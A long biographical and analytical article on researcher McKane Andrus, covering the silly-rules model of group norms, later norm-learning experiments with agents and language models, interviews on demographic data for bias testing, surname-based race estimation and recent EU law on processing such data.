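# McKane Andrus: career and research on social norms, fairness and demographic data

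## Career, collaborators and publications

McKane Andrus is a researcher who studies how artificial intelligence relates to social norms, discrimination and the measurement of people. Andrus began doing research at the University of California, Berkeley, worked from 2020 to 2022 at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, and then became a doctoral researcher in Human Centered Design and Engineering at the University of Washington. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists twelve papers by Andrus from 2019 to 2025, but one appears twice, as a preprint and as a journal article, so there are eleven distinct papers. Most have several authors.

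### Alignment, fairness and demographic data

The papers span AI alignment and algorithmic fairness, two fields with different concerns and little contact. AI alignment aims to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. A designer has to specify an objective, but people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a system can do very well on the stated objective while doing something its designer would have forbidden. One response is to have the machine learn the objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues published in 2016, a person and a machine play a game for a shared payoff that only the person knows, and the machine must infer it from the person's actions.

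The field of algorithmic fairness measures and tries to reduce unjust differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. It grew quickly after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used for pretrial detention. Some researchers define fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. Others compare groups, either by how often the system accepts their members or by how often it makes mistakes about them, and these group measures can conflict. Suppose a lender has equal error rates for two groups, accepting 90% of the applicants in each who would repay and 20% of those who would default. If 80% of one group would repay but only 50% of the other, the lender accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the first group and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of the second. When repayment rates differ between the groups, the lender can equalise both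 measures only by accepting repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which defeats the purpose of screening. Choosing which measure to use is as much a moral decision as a technical one.

Demographic data describes which social categories a person belongs to, such as race, gender, age or sexuality. Without it, the lender in the example cannot see the disparity. If the two groups are the same size, the lender sees only an overall acceptance rate of 65.5%. Much of Andrus's work at the Partnership concerned what stops organisations from collecting this data and what harm collecting it can do.

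### Berkeley

Andrus earned two undergraduate degrees at Berkeley, one in computer science with a concentration in AI and one in interdisciplinary studies with a concentration in technology and inequality. The Partnership on AI's staff biography lists a subsequent master's degree in human-robot interaction, while The Org's *McKane Andrus*, an entry in a directory of company staff, lists it as electrical engineering and computer sciences. Human-robot interaction was probably the specialism within that department.

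According to The Org, Andrus was an undergraduate researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that works on alignment. The research covered justice in machine learning and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a desired result. Andrus then held a graduate post at Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, working on algorithms that generate models of humans.

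Andrus's early collaborators came from law and computer science. With Hadfield-Menell, then at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield, Andrus wrote a model of why communities keep rules that seem pointless. They presented it in *Legible Normativity* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) at a conference in Montreal in June 2018. Hadfield was then at the University of Southern California. The *Program Guide* (2019) for AIES, the annual conference on AI, ethics and society, lists her at the University of Toronto, as the chair responsible for law and policy. AIES met in Honolulu in January 2019, and the paper on silly rules was scheduled for the 27th. A paper by Andrus and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was scheduled for the 28th. It covered how to audit the social measurements that machine learning relies on.

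The same conference's proceedings include another paper by Andrus, *On Serving Two Masters: Directing Critical Technical Practice towards Human-Compatibility in AI*. The term "critical technical practice" comes from Philip Agre, who advocated it while working at the MIT AI Lab (Blackwell 2025, *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*). Agre was concerned that assumptions about people enter a program through its most basic design decisions. He wanted engineers to examine those assumptions while continuing to engineer, and he thought this would require a split identity, with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique (quoted in Northeastern University's *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*). Design and critique are presumably the two masters. The subtitle directs Agre's practice towards the goal in the Berkeley center's name, which would make the paper an appeal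 to alignment researchers from within their own circle.

Andrus also helped to found Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in computing and Engineering (GEESE), a graduate group at Berkeley. According to the Partnership's biography, Andrus's role there was organising and community-building around "socially amenable AI". After leaving Berkeley, Andrus also wrote a longer paper with colleagues from the university on what graduate students in AI ought to learn about society.

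### *AI Development for the Public Interest*

In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues ask why researchers who all say they serve the public interest mean such different things by it. The paper is in the proceedings of a 2020 IEEE symposium on technology and society, and the authors posted it online in February 2021. Their names are listed alphabetically, which marks equal contribution according to a note on the paper. Sarah Dean and Nathan Lambert were in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, Gilbert was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Tom Zick was at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

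They compare the histories of three areas of AI research and argue that researchers in each inherited a particular fear and built their mathematics around it. AI safety researchers fear extinction, so they forecast what future systems will be able to do and try to align them with human goals. Researchers in fair machine learning fear inequality, so they produce fairness criteria. The third area, which they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, covers robots, automated vehicles and other machines that have to act around people. Researchers there fear accidents, and their mathematics treats people as disturbances that a controller must withstand. For example, a researcher might plan a lane change by predicting what nearby drivers will do, then add a safety check that takes over if a driver does something outside the expected range.

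Andrus and colleagues use five "abstraction traps" from a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst and four co-authors to show what each area leaves out. The framing trap is defining the system too narrowly, and the portability trap is applying a tool in a setting it does not fit. Researchers fall into both when their fairness methods treat a loan decision and a pretrial detention decision as the same problem, since courts and banks work very differently. The formalism trap is assuming that a formula captures what people mean by a word such as "fair", when people often judge fairness by the procedure and not by the numbers. The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a technology changes the society around it. Researchers who study automated vehicles, for example, model their effect on traffic but seldom ask whether they should be the dominant form of transport.

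The solutionism trap is the belief that technology alone can settle a political problem. The authors' example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which made consent one of the grounds for processing personal data but left the requirement badly underspecified. Large companies filled the gap with their own standards before the law could catch up. The authors conclude that engineers need to be able to contest such standards in public rather than wait for courts to interpret them.

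The traps make a usable checklist, and the paper recommends working through it backwards, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing. But its authors do not think a checklist is enough. One of their examples is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model by Andrus's earlier co-author. It can serve as a scheme of incentives between a principal and an agent or as an interface between a user and a robot. A student who has learned only the mathematics may not notice that these uses are different and affect the people involved differently.

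They propose clinics, modeled on medical and legal training, in which graduate students would work with clients over a long period and provide a real service under a professor's supervision. They chose graduate students because this group teaches undergraduates, does much of the new research and later takes leadership roles at technology companies. They think ethics courses can make students cautious but cannot teach them where AI is appropriate.

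Engineers might object that people solve problems by narrowing them, and the paper largely agrees. It accepts that technical work will always need abstraction, and asks researchers to choose their boundaries deliberately and explain them to the people affected. That seems to me the more defensible half of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the proposal for clinics. That proposal rests on analogy. The paper reports no trial of it and leaves the details to future work, and it is unclear who the client would be when a single model makes decisions about millions of people. The account of AI safety also reflects when it was written. The field had no conference of its own, and the paper names OpenAI, next to the Berkeley center, as an example of a specialised safety lab.

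### The Partnership on AI

According to The Org, Andrus worked as a report contractor for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, in late 2019, and then at the Partnership from January 2020 to August 2022. Andrus became senior research associate on the fairness, transparency and accountability team. The job covered legal and organisational obstacles to using demographic data and explainability tools, and methods for making AI research more accountable. The Partnership's staff list names Christine Custis as head of the programme.

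Andrus was, however, first author of the two main papers on demographic data from those years. The first drew on 38 interviews with practitioners, and its co-authors included Jeffrey Brown, the Partnership's research fellow for diversity and inclusion, and Alice Xiang, who had joined as a research scientist by 2019. Xiang had already argued in *AI Ethics Requires a Bridge Between Theory & Practice* (2019) that ethical dilemmas in AI often arise from technical decisions that look harmless, such as the choice of training data. Sarah Villeneuve, a program lead on the fairness team, co-authored the second, a 2022 paper on the risks of collecting demographic data.

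Andrus had a smaller part in several other works. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), by Umang Bhatt, Andrus, Adrian Weller and Xiang, deals with methods for showing why a model gave a particular output. Andrus and colleagues cite it among several calls to study how the people who receive such explanations interpret them, and whether the explanations serve their purpose. *Attrition of Workers with Minoritized Identities on AI Teams* (2022) is about the departure of these workers from the teams that build AI systems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* brings together work from several disciplines on the software that chooses what people see online. It came out as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in September 2024.

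### University of Washington

Andrus moved to Seattle in September 2022, according to The Org, the only source for the exact months of Andrus's jobs. Dated documents agree with the directory where they overlap. The public interest paper lists the Partnership as Andrus's affiliation, and the university's records place Andrus in the Washington department in 2025.

In 2023 Andrus contributed to *Back to "Back to Labor"*, which revisits the political economy of computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how people use computers to work together. Andrus's Partnership biography already lists political economy, which includes the question of who owns and profits from technology, among the disciplines behind the work.

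Andrus's main publication from the University of Washington so far is a 2025 paper on activism and the authority of data, written with Sucheta Ghoshal and Sayamindu Dasgupta, both assistant professors in the department. Ghoshal is a community organiser as well as a researcher. She studies forms of computing that resist the aims of states and markets, and directs a group called Inquilab (University of Washington, *Sucheta Ghoshal*). Dasgupta directs the Learning, Epistemology, & Design Lab (University of Washington, *2026 HCDE Research Showcase*, 2026). The department's news updates record the article in May 2025, a related talk by Andrus at the Society for Social Studies of Science in September, and an honorable mention for the article at that year's conference on computer-supported cooperative work (University of Washington, 2025).

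The 7 November 2025 notice of that award is the latest dated evidence of Andrus's post at the University of Washington. The university's 2026 updates, which run to 20 November, include no new publication, talk or award by Andrus. The updates cover only achievements, so they can't be used to tell whether Andrus is still there.

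## A model of why groups keep rules that seem pointless

*Legible Normativity* is part of Andrus's work on AI alignment at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that AI systems will have to follow human norms and laws. Nobody can write all of these down in advance, so machines will have to learn many of them by watching people. They use "normativity" for the human practice of classing some actions as punishable and punishing those who do them, and they call it legible when an observer can read it easily. (Andrus was warier of legibility in later work, where it meant making people legible to institutions.) *Legible Normativity* argues that a machine will misread human rules unless it can recognise the ones that have no direct use.

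An important rule, in their terms, is one that directly benefits others when someone follows it. A driver who keeps to the speed limit, for example, lowers other people's risk of an accident. Following a silly rule, such as one that people cover their heads in public, gives no direct material benefit to anyone else. Someone who goes bareheaded may cause offence and suffer for it, but leaves nobody materially worse off. The label "silly" describes only the payoffs, and such a rule can mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

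### The Awá arrow makers

The paper's main example comes from a 2011 ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. They use only dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used only nine arrows. They shot most of the game with a shotgun.

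Suppose a designer asks an AI system to learn arrow-making by watching these men. The system might use inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a goal from behaviour, to work out which steps make an arrow fly and drop the rest. Its arrows would work but break the rules of the Awá. Bright feathers, for instance, belong to the world of spirits and ancestors, and women use them for the headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals. One man in the village does use bright feathers on his arrows, which are 2.3 metres long, while other men's are at most 1.7 metres. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

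That is the authors' best evidence that these habits are rules, but it is only one case. The ethnographers describe the odd arrows as "another sign" of the man's estrangement, so he may have been an outsider for other reasons too.

### The game

To explain why a group would keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapt a theory by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which social order depends on ordinary people's willingness to punish. In the model, a group has a fixed set of rules that everyone knows. Some members are punishers, who act against every violation they witness, and the others never punish. Members don't know how common punishers are. They repeat these steps:

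1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group or leave and receive 0.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and chance picks the rule that governs each meeting.
3. Punishers pay a cost, c, to signal that they will punish. Everyone sees the signals.
4. Chance makes one of the pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. Everyone learns whether the rule is silly or important.
6. An outsider, called the scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
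7. Under an important rule the victim gains R if the scofflaw obeys and loses R if not. Under a silly rule the victim gains and loses nothing.

The printed payoff formulas don't match this description. In both the preprint and the conference version, they add c to the payoff of a bystander who punishes and subtract it from the payoff of one who doesn't. In the text, punishers lose c and everyone else loses nothing, which is the only reading that makes sense of the argument.

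Each member counts the punishers (α) and non-punishers (β) they have met, and estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as p = α/(α+β). The starting counts represent the member's initial beliefs. Leaving is permanent because someone who leaves sees no more signals that could change their mind.

If R is 1 and 60% of members are punishers, a victim under an important rule can expect a payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If only 40% are punishers, the expected payoff is −0.2. Ignoring signalling costs, membership is worth having only if more than half the group will punish.

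### What members learn from silly rules

In the model, punishers signal their willingness to punish in every encounter. A dispute over head coverings therefore reveals as much about a neighbour as a dispute over theft, without putting the victim at risk. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* summarises a 2020 talk in which Hadfield described how silly rules let members find the answer to "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?"

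The model's measure of how many silly rules a group has is density, d, the probability that a silly rule governs a given meeting. At a density of 0.9, members have on average ten meetings for every important one. The authors assume that silly meetings are additional to important ones and fit into the same stretch of time. They therefore have to adjust the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a payoff is worth for each meeting that a member must wait for it. The adjusted factor is

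γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and no silly rules, the discount weights on all future meetings add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, the adjusted discount factor is 0.99 and the weights add up to 100, but only a tenth of the meetings are important, so the total for those is again 10. Adding silly rules leaves the expected value of the important meetings unchanged.

The paper's main theoretical result, Proposition 2, concerns the value of perfect information, meaning how much more a member could expect to earn by knowing the true share of punishers from the start. If signalling is free, this value goes to zero as density approaches 1. The proof uses a simple strategy in which a member stays for 1/√(1 − d) meetings and then decides permanently whether to leave. At density 0.9999 that is 100 meetings, of which on average only 0.01 are important. As density approaches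 1, the number of signals the member sees grows without limit while the expected number of important meetings falls towards zero, so the member learns the share of punishers at almost no risk. An optimal strategy must do at least as well as this simple one.

The authors also state that a higher density is always better when signalling is free. That is plausible, since a member can ignore free information, but the proof covers only the limit.

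The extra signals matter because a small sample can sharply change a member's estimate. Suppose a member starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, a weakly held belief that 60% are punishers. One meeting with a non-punisher cuts the estimate to 1.2/3 = 0.4. If the member instead has ten meetings, four of them with punishers, the estimate falls to 5.2/12, or about 0.43, which is similar but based on much more evidence. An optimal member would not necessarily leave at either point, because staying a little longer could show that the group is sound, and the member can still leave if it is not.

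In the time it takes to have ten important meetings, a member of a group without silly rules sees ten signals, and a member of a group at density 0.9 sees about a hundred. If 60% of members are punishers, the chance of wrongly estimating that punishers are a minority is about 17% after ten signals and 2% after a hundred. If the true share has dropped to 40%, the chance of still believing that they are a majority is about 37% after ten signals and 3% after a hundred. More signals therefore help members stay in a good group and leave a bad one.

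### The simulations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three hypotheses by simulating groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting. They scaled time so that groups with different densities had the same number of important meetings per timestep.

They began with stable groups, in which 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of it (α = 30, β = 20). Silly rules harmed these groups. With a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members throughout. A punisher is the victim half the time, so she gains on average 0.1 per important meeting. At density 0.9, she signals ten times for each important meeting, at a total cost of 0.2, which exceeds her gain. As the signalling cost came down, groups with more silly rules began to survive.

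The authors next simulated a false alarm, keeping the share of punishers at 60% but weakening members' beliefs to α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups at density 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members, half their original size. Low-density groups that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised, so silly rules clearly helped.

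In the last scenario, beliefs were just as weak, but the share of punishers was now 40%, so members did better to leave. With a signalling cost of 0.0005, most high-density groups collapsed within a few timesteps, while low-density groups took much longer. The authors call this adaptability, but the term is narrow here because nobody in the model can repair a failing group by starting to punish or by changing the rules. Quick collapse benefits members only because they can leave safely, with a payoff of 0.

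### What the argument depends on

The results hold only if silly meetings come on top of important ones. If people had time for only a fixed number of meetings, a group at density 0.9 would see no more signals than a group without silly rules, and it would have a tenth as many of the meetings that make membership worthwhile. A disapproving glance at someone's clothes takes no time, so the assumption suits dress codes. It suits the Awá less well, because their arrow-making takes four hours a day. The model also leaves out the burden of obeying such a rule, because the scofflaws who obey or break the rules are not members of the group. The only burden it includes is that of signalling a willingness to punish.

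The model also assumes that anyone who enforces silly rules enforces important ones. If the neighbours who police clothing ignored theft, watching them would teach nothing about theft. In real communities, the overlap is probably partial. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, the informal rules about enforcement vary substantially across societies. The value of a silly rule as a signal would then vary too.

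Another weakness is that signalling burdens only punishers, which gives them the most reason to leave. Each punisher who leaves makes the group worse for those who remain. Members in the model do not foresee this, because they treat the share of punishers as fixed.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the model shows only how silly rules could help a group, not why groups have them. Groups may instead keep silly rules as an easy way to show membership, or people may copy everything their elders do because they can't tell which customs keep them alive.

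### Taboos among learning agents

A team that included Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, but not Andrus, later tested whether silly rules benefit agents that learn by trial and error. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) first described the experiment in a two-page abstract, *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement and Compliance Behaviors*. The full paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2022.

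The agents move around a small two-dimensional world and earn four points for each berry they eat. Berries of one colour are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts earning only one point per berry. Because of the delay, the agents struggle to connect the loss with its cause. They can also fire a beam that takes 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the agent it hits.

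Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no taboos. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the other agents, which then earned 15 points for hitting it with the beam. The third also made a harmless berry taboo in the same way. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time, and they trained 15 populations in each condition with a taboo.

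The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. They did learn with one taboo, and with two they learned to punish sooner and then avoided the poison more reliably. The groups' total rewards, minus losses from punishment, were compared in each of ten training periods. Groups with the silly rule did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. According to the 2020 abstract, the advantage grew with larger groups, more types of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect.

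The abstract presents this as support for the 2018 finding, but the explanation is different. Members in the 2018 model know how to punish but are unsure whether others will. Köster's agents start out knowing nothing, and the extra taboo gives them practice. In both studies, silly rules help while there is something to learn and become a burden afterwards.

The experiment also does not test the link between silly and important rules. Punishing works the same way and earns the same reward for both taboos, so skill at enforcing one was bound to carry over to the other. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they built in the reward for punishing without showing that such a reward would evolve, and that 12 agents are too few to reflect a human society.

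### Silly rules and AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that did not distinguish silly rules from important ones might expect both to vary equally from place to place. Important rules tend to differ only for a reason, while silly rules can differ for any reason or none. A system that had learned one society's rules would therefore be too confident that other societies had the same dress code, and not confident enough that they had similar rules about speeding.

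The other mistake is to treat every enforced rule as equally valuable. This does no harm until following all the rules becomes very burdensome. A system might then cut back on all of them equally, when it should protect the important ones and compromise on the silly ones. The advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the paper's simulations, in which silly rules are most useful when members are unsure whether their group still holds together. A crisis that makes rules burdensome may also create that uncertainty.

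A system has to learn rules before it can sort them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents designed for this task, which quickly learned norms by observing experienced agents and maintained them as the population changed. Two papers from late 2026, both co-authored by Hadfield, test large language models instead. Both use silly rules so that the models cannot rely on norms learned in training.

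In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer join a group of models that were answering difficult exam questions together. The group followed one of 48 hidden rules, such as including a smiley or writing "plok" in place of "therefore", and replied "No response." to a newcomer that broke it. Newcomers that could only look back over earlier debates mostly failed to learn the rule. Adding a component that rewrote the newcomer's answers to fit the group improved results, but this component also copied personal quirks that nobody enforced. The copying continued even when the researchers made it a disadvantage by limiting answers to 200 words and giving group members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The best model's scores on the questions and on following the rule both fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy useless actions less when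 copying puts them at a disadvantage.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar space with one of 50 hidden rules, such as which door to use or how to queue. A red X appeared over anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps of learning, Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without a violation in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when it was told the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule. The human figure was 88%, but it counts only the best performance on each rule.

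The two papers differ on copying. Li and colleagues gave every background agent an irrelevant habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule. But they tested this only on the eight rules the model had already mastered, and the red X marked exactly which agent had broken the rule. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers received only silence as a signal, which is closer to how people often show disapproval.

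The models in *NormGym* learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply, a result that matters more for the 2018 argument. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it, and gave it up only after it was penalized itself. Group members in the 2018 model benefit from silly rules because they learn from every signal they see. A machine that learns mostly from its own punishment would benefit much less from them. Neither paper tests whether a model can tell a silly rule from an important one, since all the rules in both are silly.

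Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open what happens to people when many of the agents around them ignore silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. Judging by their model, people who disregard the machines would just see fewer signals. The damage could be worse if people count the machines as members who do not punish. In a group where 60% of the people are punishers, replacing a fifth of the members with such machines would lower the apparent share to 48%, below the point at which membership seems worthwhile, even if the machines enforced every important rule.

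One answer is for AI agents to help enforce norms as well as comply with them, as Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026. The 2018 paper had already raised the concern that a silly rule may become fixed once robots enforce it, and that people may then learn less about one another from it. The two experiments of 2026 do not settle the matter, because the newcomer in both can be punished but cannot punish others.

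## Interviews with practitioners who test algorithms for bias

At the Partnership on AI, Andrus moved from studying simulated groups to interviewing people who test real systems. Most fairness tools, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, need demographic data that many companies do not have. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) examines how practitioners deal with the missing data.

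The team interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations in video calls of 60 to 75 minutes. Of the participants, 34 worked at for-profit technology companies and about 80% worked in the US. The team recruited them through its own professional networks, mailing lists, LinkedIn searches, news articles and referrals. Interviewers asked participants about times they had tried, successfully or not, to use demographic data to check for bias. The team then labelled passages in a quarter of the transcripts by topic, grouped the labels into themes, and applied and extended those themes across the full set.

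Interviews like these can show which obstacles exist and how they work, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked for people who already worked on bias or knew the relevant rules. This leaves out companies that never check for bias. Finance and healthcare had only four participants each. Only four of the 38 participants had legal or policy roles, so most of the evidence about cautious lawyers comes from their colleagues. The team did not interview the people whose data the companies would collect.

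### The missing data on race

Almost every participant described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had data on gender and age, and often used it to look for bias. Few practitioners outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. They nevertheless considered race important in every field. One participant at a social media company said that people responded to every assessment by asking, "Where's race?"

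Privacy law partly explains this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes race, religion and sexuality but not gender or age. Few participants thought that the GDPR ruled out collecting data on race, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. The GDPR also influenced companies in the US, where legal teams adopted the principle of collecting only the data a company needs. Bias testing is hard to justify under that principle, since a team often can't show that it needs the data until it has looked for a problem. Several participants recalled requests that failed for this reason.

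Guessing people's race did not avoid the problem. Some privacy laws let users request a copy of the data a company holds on them, so companies worried that they might have to reveal their guesses. Outside auditors often had to give advice without seeing any client data. One worked with the client's staff to diagram how discrimination could enter the system, and used that instead.

### Estimating race from surname and address

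US law requires lenders to collect demographic data from mortgage applicants but nearly bars them from collecting it for other kinds of credit, even though it forbids discrimination there too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises lenders, therefore estimated the race of applicants for car loans and similar products. Participants from finance said their institutions had copied its method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

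BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to the census. It then adjusts these shares for the applicant's neighbourhood. For an applicant with surname s who lives in neighbourhood g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose, to keep it to two groups, that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The two products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 40% to 1.2/1.8, or about 67%.

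An analyst can then compare approval rates by counting this applicant as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) tested the method on mortgage applicants, because the results could be compared with their reported race. It also cited research in which the method was more accurate than surname or address alone. Adding up the probabilities in that test overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RATA Associates.

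Accurate totals do not guarantee an accurate comparison between groups. A Black applicant in a mostly white suburb may count mainly as white, and if such applicants fare differently from other Black applicants, the estimated gap can be wrong. BISG also assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites Greengard and Gelman, who study the bias this assumption introduces and propose reducing it with voter files that record surnames and locations together. McCartan and Fisher describe another method, which builds on BISG and cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters.

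The lenders' engineers never saw the estimates. A separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it discriminated. One participant thought the institution wanted testing to be a "black box", partly so that nobody could design a model to evade the tests. The drawback is that the engineers learn little about their models' effects.

Practitioners in hiring were in a better position, because US employers already record gender and race on a government form. One participant from this field was baffled that anyone would infer race at all. Hiring practitioners also had a target, the "80% rule". Under this rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. An employer that shortlisted 76% of one group and 55% of another would miss this target, since 55 is about 72% of 76.

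### Reasons not to look

In less regulated fields, participants described a fear that a company could make itself liable by finding discrimination it had no plan to fix. Lawyers weighed the benefits of testing against the chance that the results would leak or end up in a lawsuit. The same fear affected banks, which may ask some customers for demographic data in optional surveys. Very few people answered, but one participant noted that a higher response rate could increase the bank's liability. The bank used the few answers it had only to check data it had inferred or compiled from other sources.

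Companies also worried about how asking users for demographic data would look. One participant imagined users asking why a company already in trouble over data now wanted to know their race. Public criticism of a biased product led some companies to begin limited collection. Without that pressure, bias work had to compete with other projects. Some practitioners had to show that it would help the company meet its performance targets, and the work could end if they failed.

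### Categories and remedies

Even practitioners who had demographic data doubted what it meant. One platform recorded gender as male, female, custom or unknown, but "unknown" covered both users who had declined to answer and those who had never provided an answer. A participant in hiring complained that the official form had only six boxes for race and two for gender. More detailed categories, however, leave fewer people in each group. Five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, so a test on 10,000 people would average fewer than ten per group.

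Practitioners also doubted that they could fix what they found. One said that when tests revealed a failure for some group, the policy team would ask why anyone had tested for it, since the company had no policy on that group. A substantial minority of participants had shelved work for similar reasons.

Healthcare was different, because providers often need demographic data for treatment and can act on a disparity wherever it arises. At one organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection, and the remedy was to provide that material rather than change the model. If they had removed the language field to avoid discriminating, as a simple fairness policy might require, they would have missed the problem.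 This is the study's clearest example of what demographic data can achieve, though it is one participant's account and includes no figures on whether patients later did better.

### Whether to lower the barriers

Andrus and colleagues argue that some of the obstacles to collecting demographic data reflect good reasons for caution, so they do not conclude that companies should be freer to collect it. A few practitioners were not confident that their own employers would keep the data from other uses. Andrus and colleagues also point to disputes over collecting racial data during the COVID pandemic, in which opponents argued that, without a commitment to reverse health inequalities, the figures would make it easier to blame disadvantaged communities for their own illness.

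The authors recommend that, before collecting demographic data, an organisation decide what it wants to achieve and give its fairness team the power to achieve it. They want any exemption from privacy law to come with stronger rules against discrimination, and the people whose data is collected to have a say in its use.

Advocates of collecting more demographic data start from the fact that discrimination is hard to prove or correct without comparing groups. Legal scholars have argued that privacy law can put the necessary data out of reach, and that regulators should therefore provide a way to collect it for audits. Andrus and colleagues cite works that take this view, including one by a member of their own team. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, similarly warns that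 too much deference to privacy can hinder efforts against discrimination. An employer usually needs demographic data to know whether it hires applicants of colour at the same rate as white applicants, and an insurer needs it to know whether it denies more claims from disabled patients.

The two sides partly agree. Bogen also rejects "widespread or incautious" collection and describes tests that need no new personal data, such as giving a CV scanner fictional names common in different communities. Andrus and colleagues accept that testing will require clear exemptions from data protection law. They disagree mainly about whether a company should measure before it knows what it will do with the results. The sepsis case supports measuring first, since nobody could have planned the remedy without seeing the disparity. But that organisation was willing and able to act on whatever it found, unlike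 many of the technology companies in the study.

### European law since the interviews

The study, presented in March 2021, describes practice at a time when it was still unclear which GDPR exemptions would cover bias testing. The UK's data protection regulator published guidance on the question while the project was under way. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, allows developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to process special category data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias.

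The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

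- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
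- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

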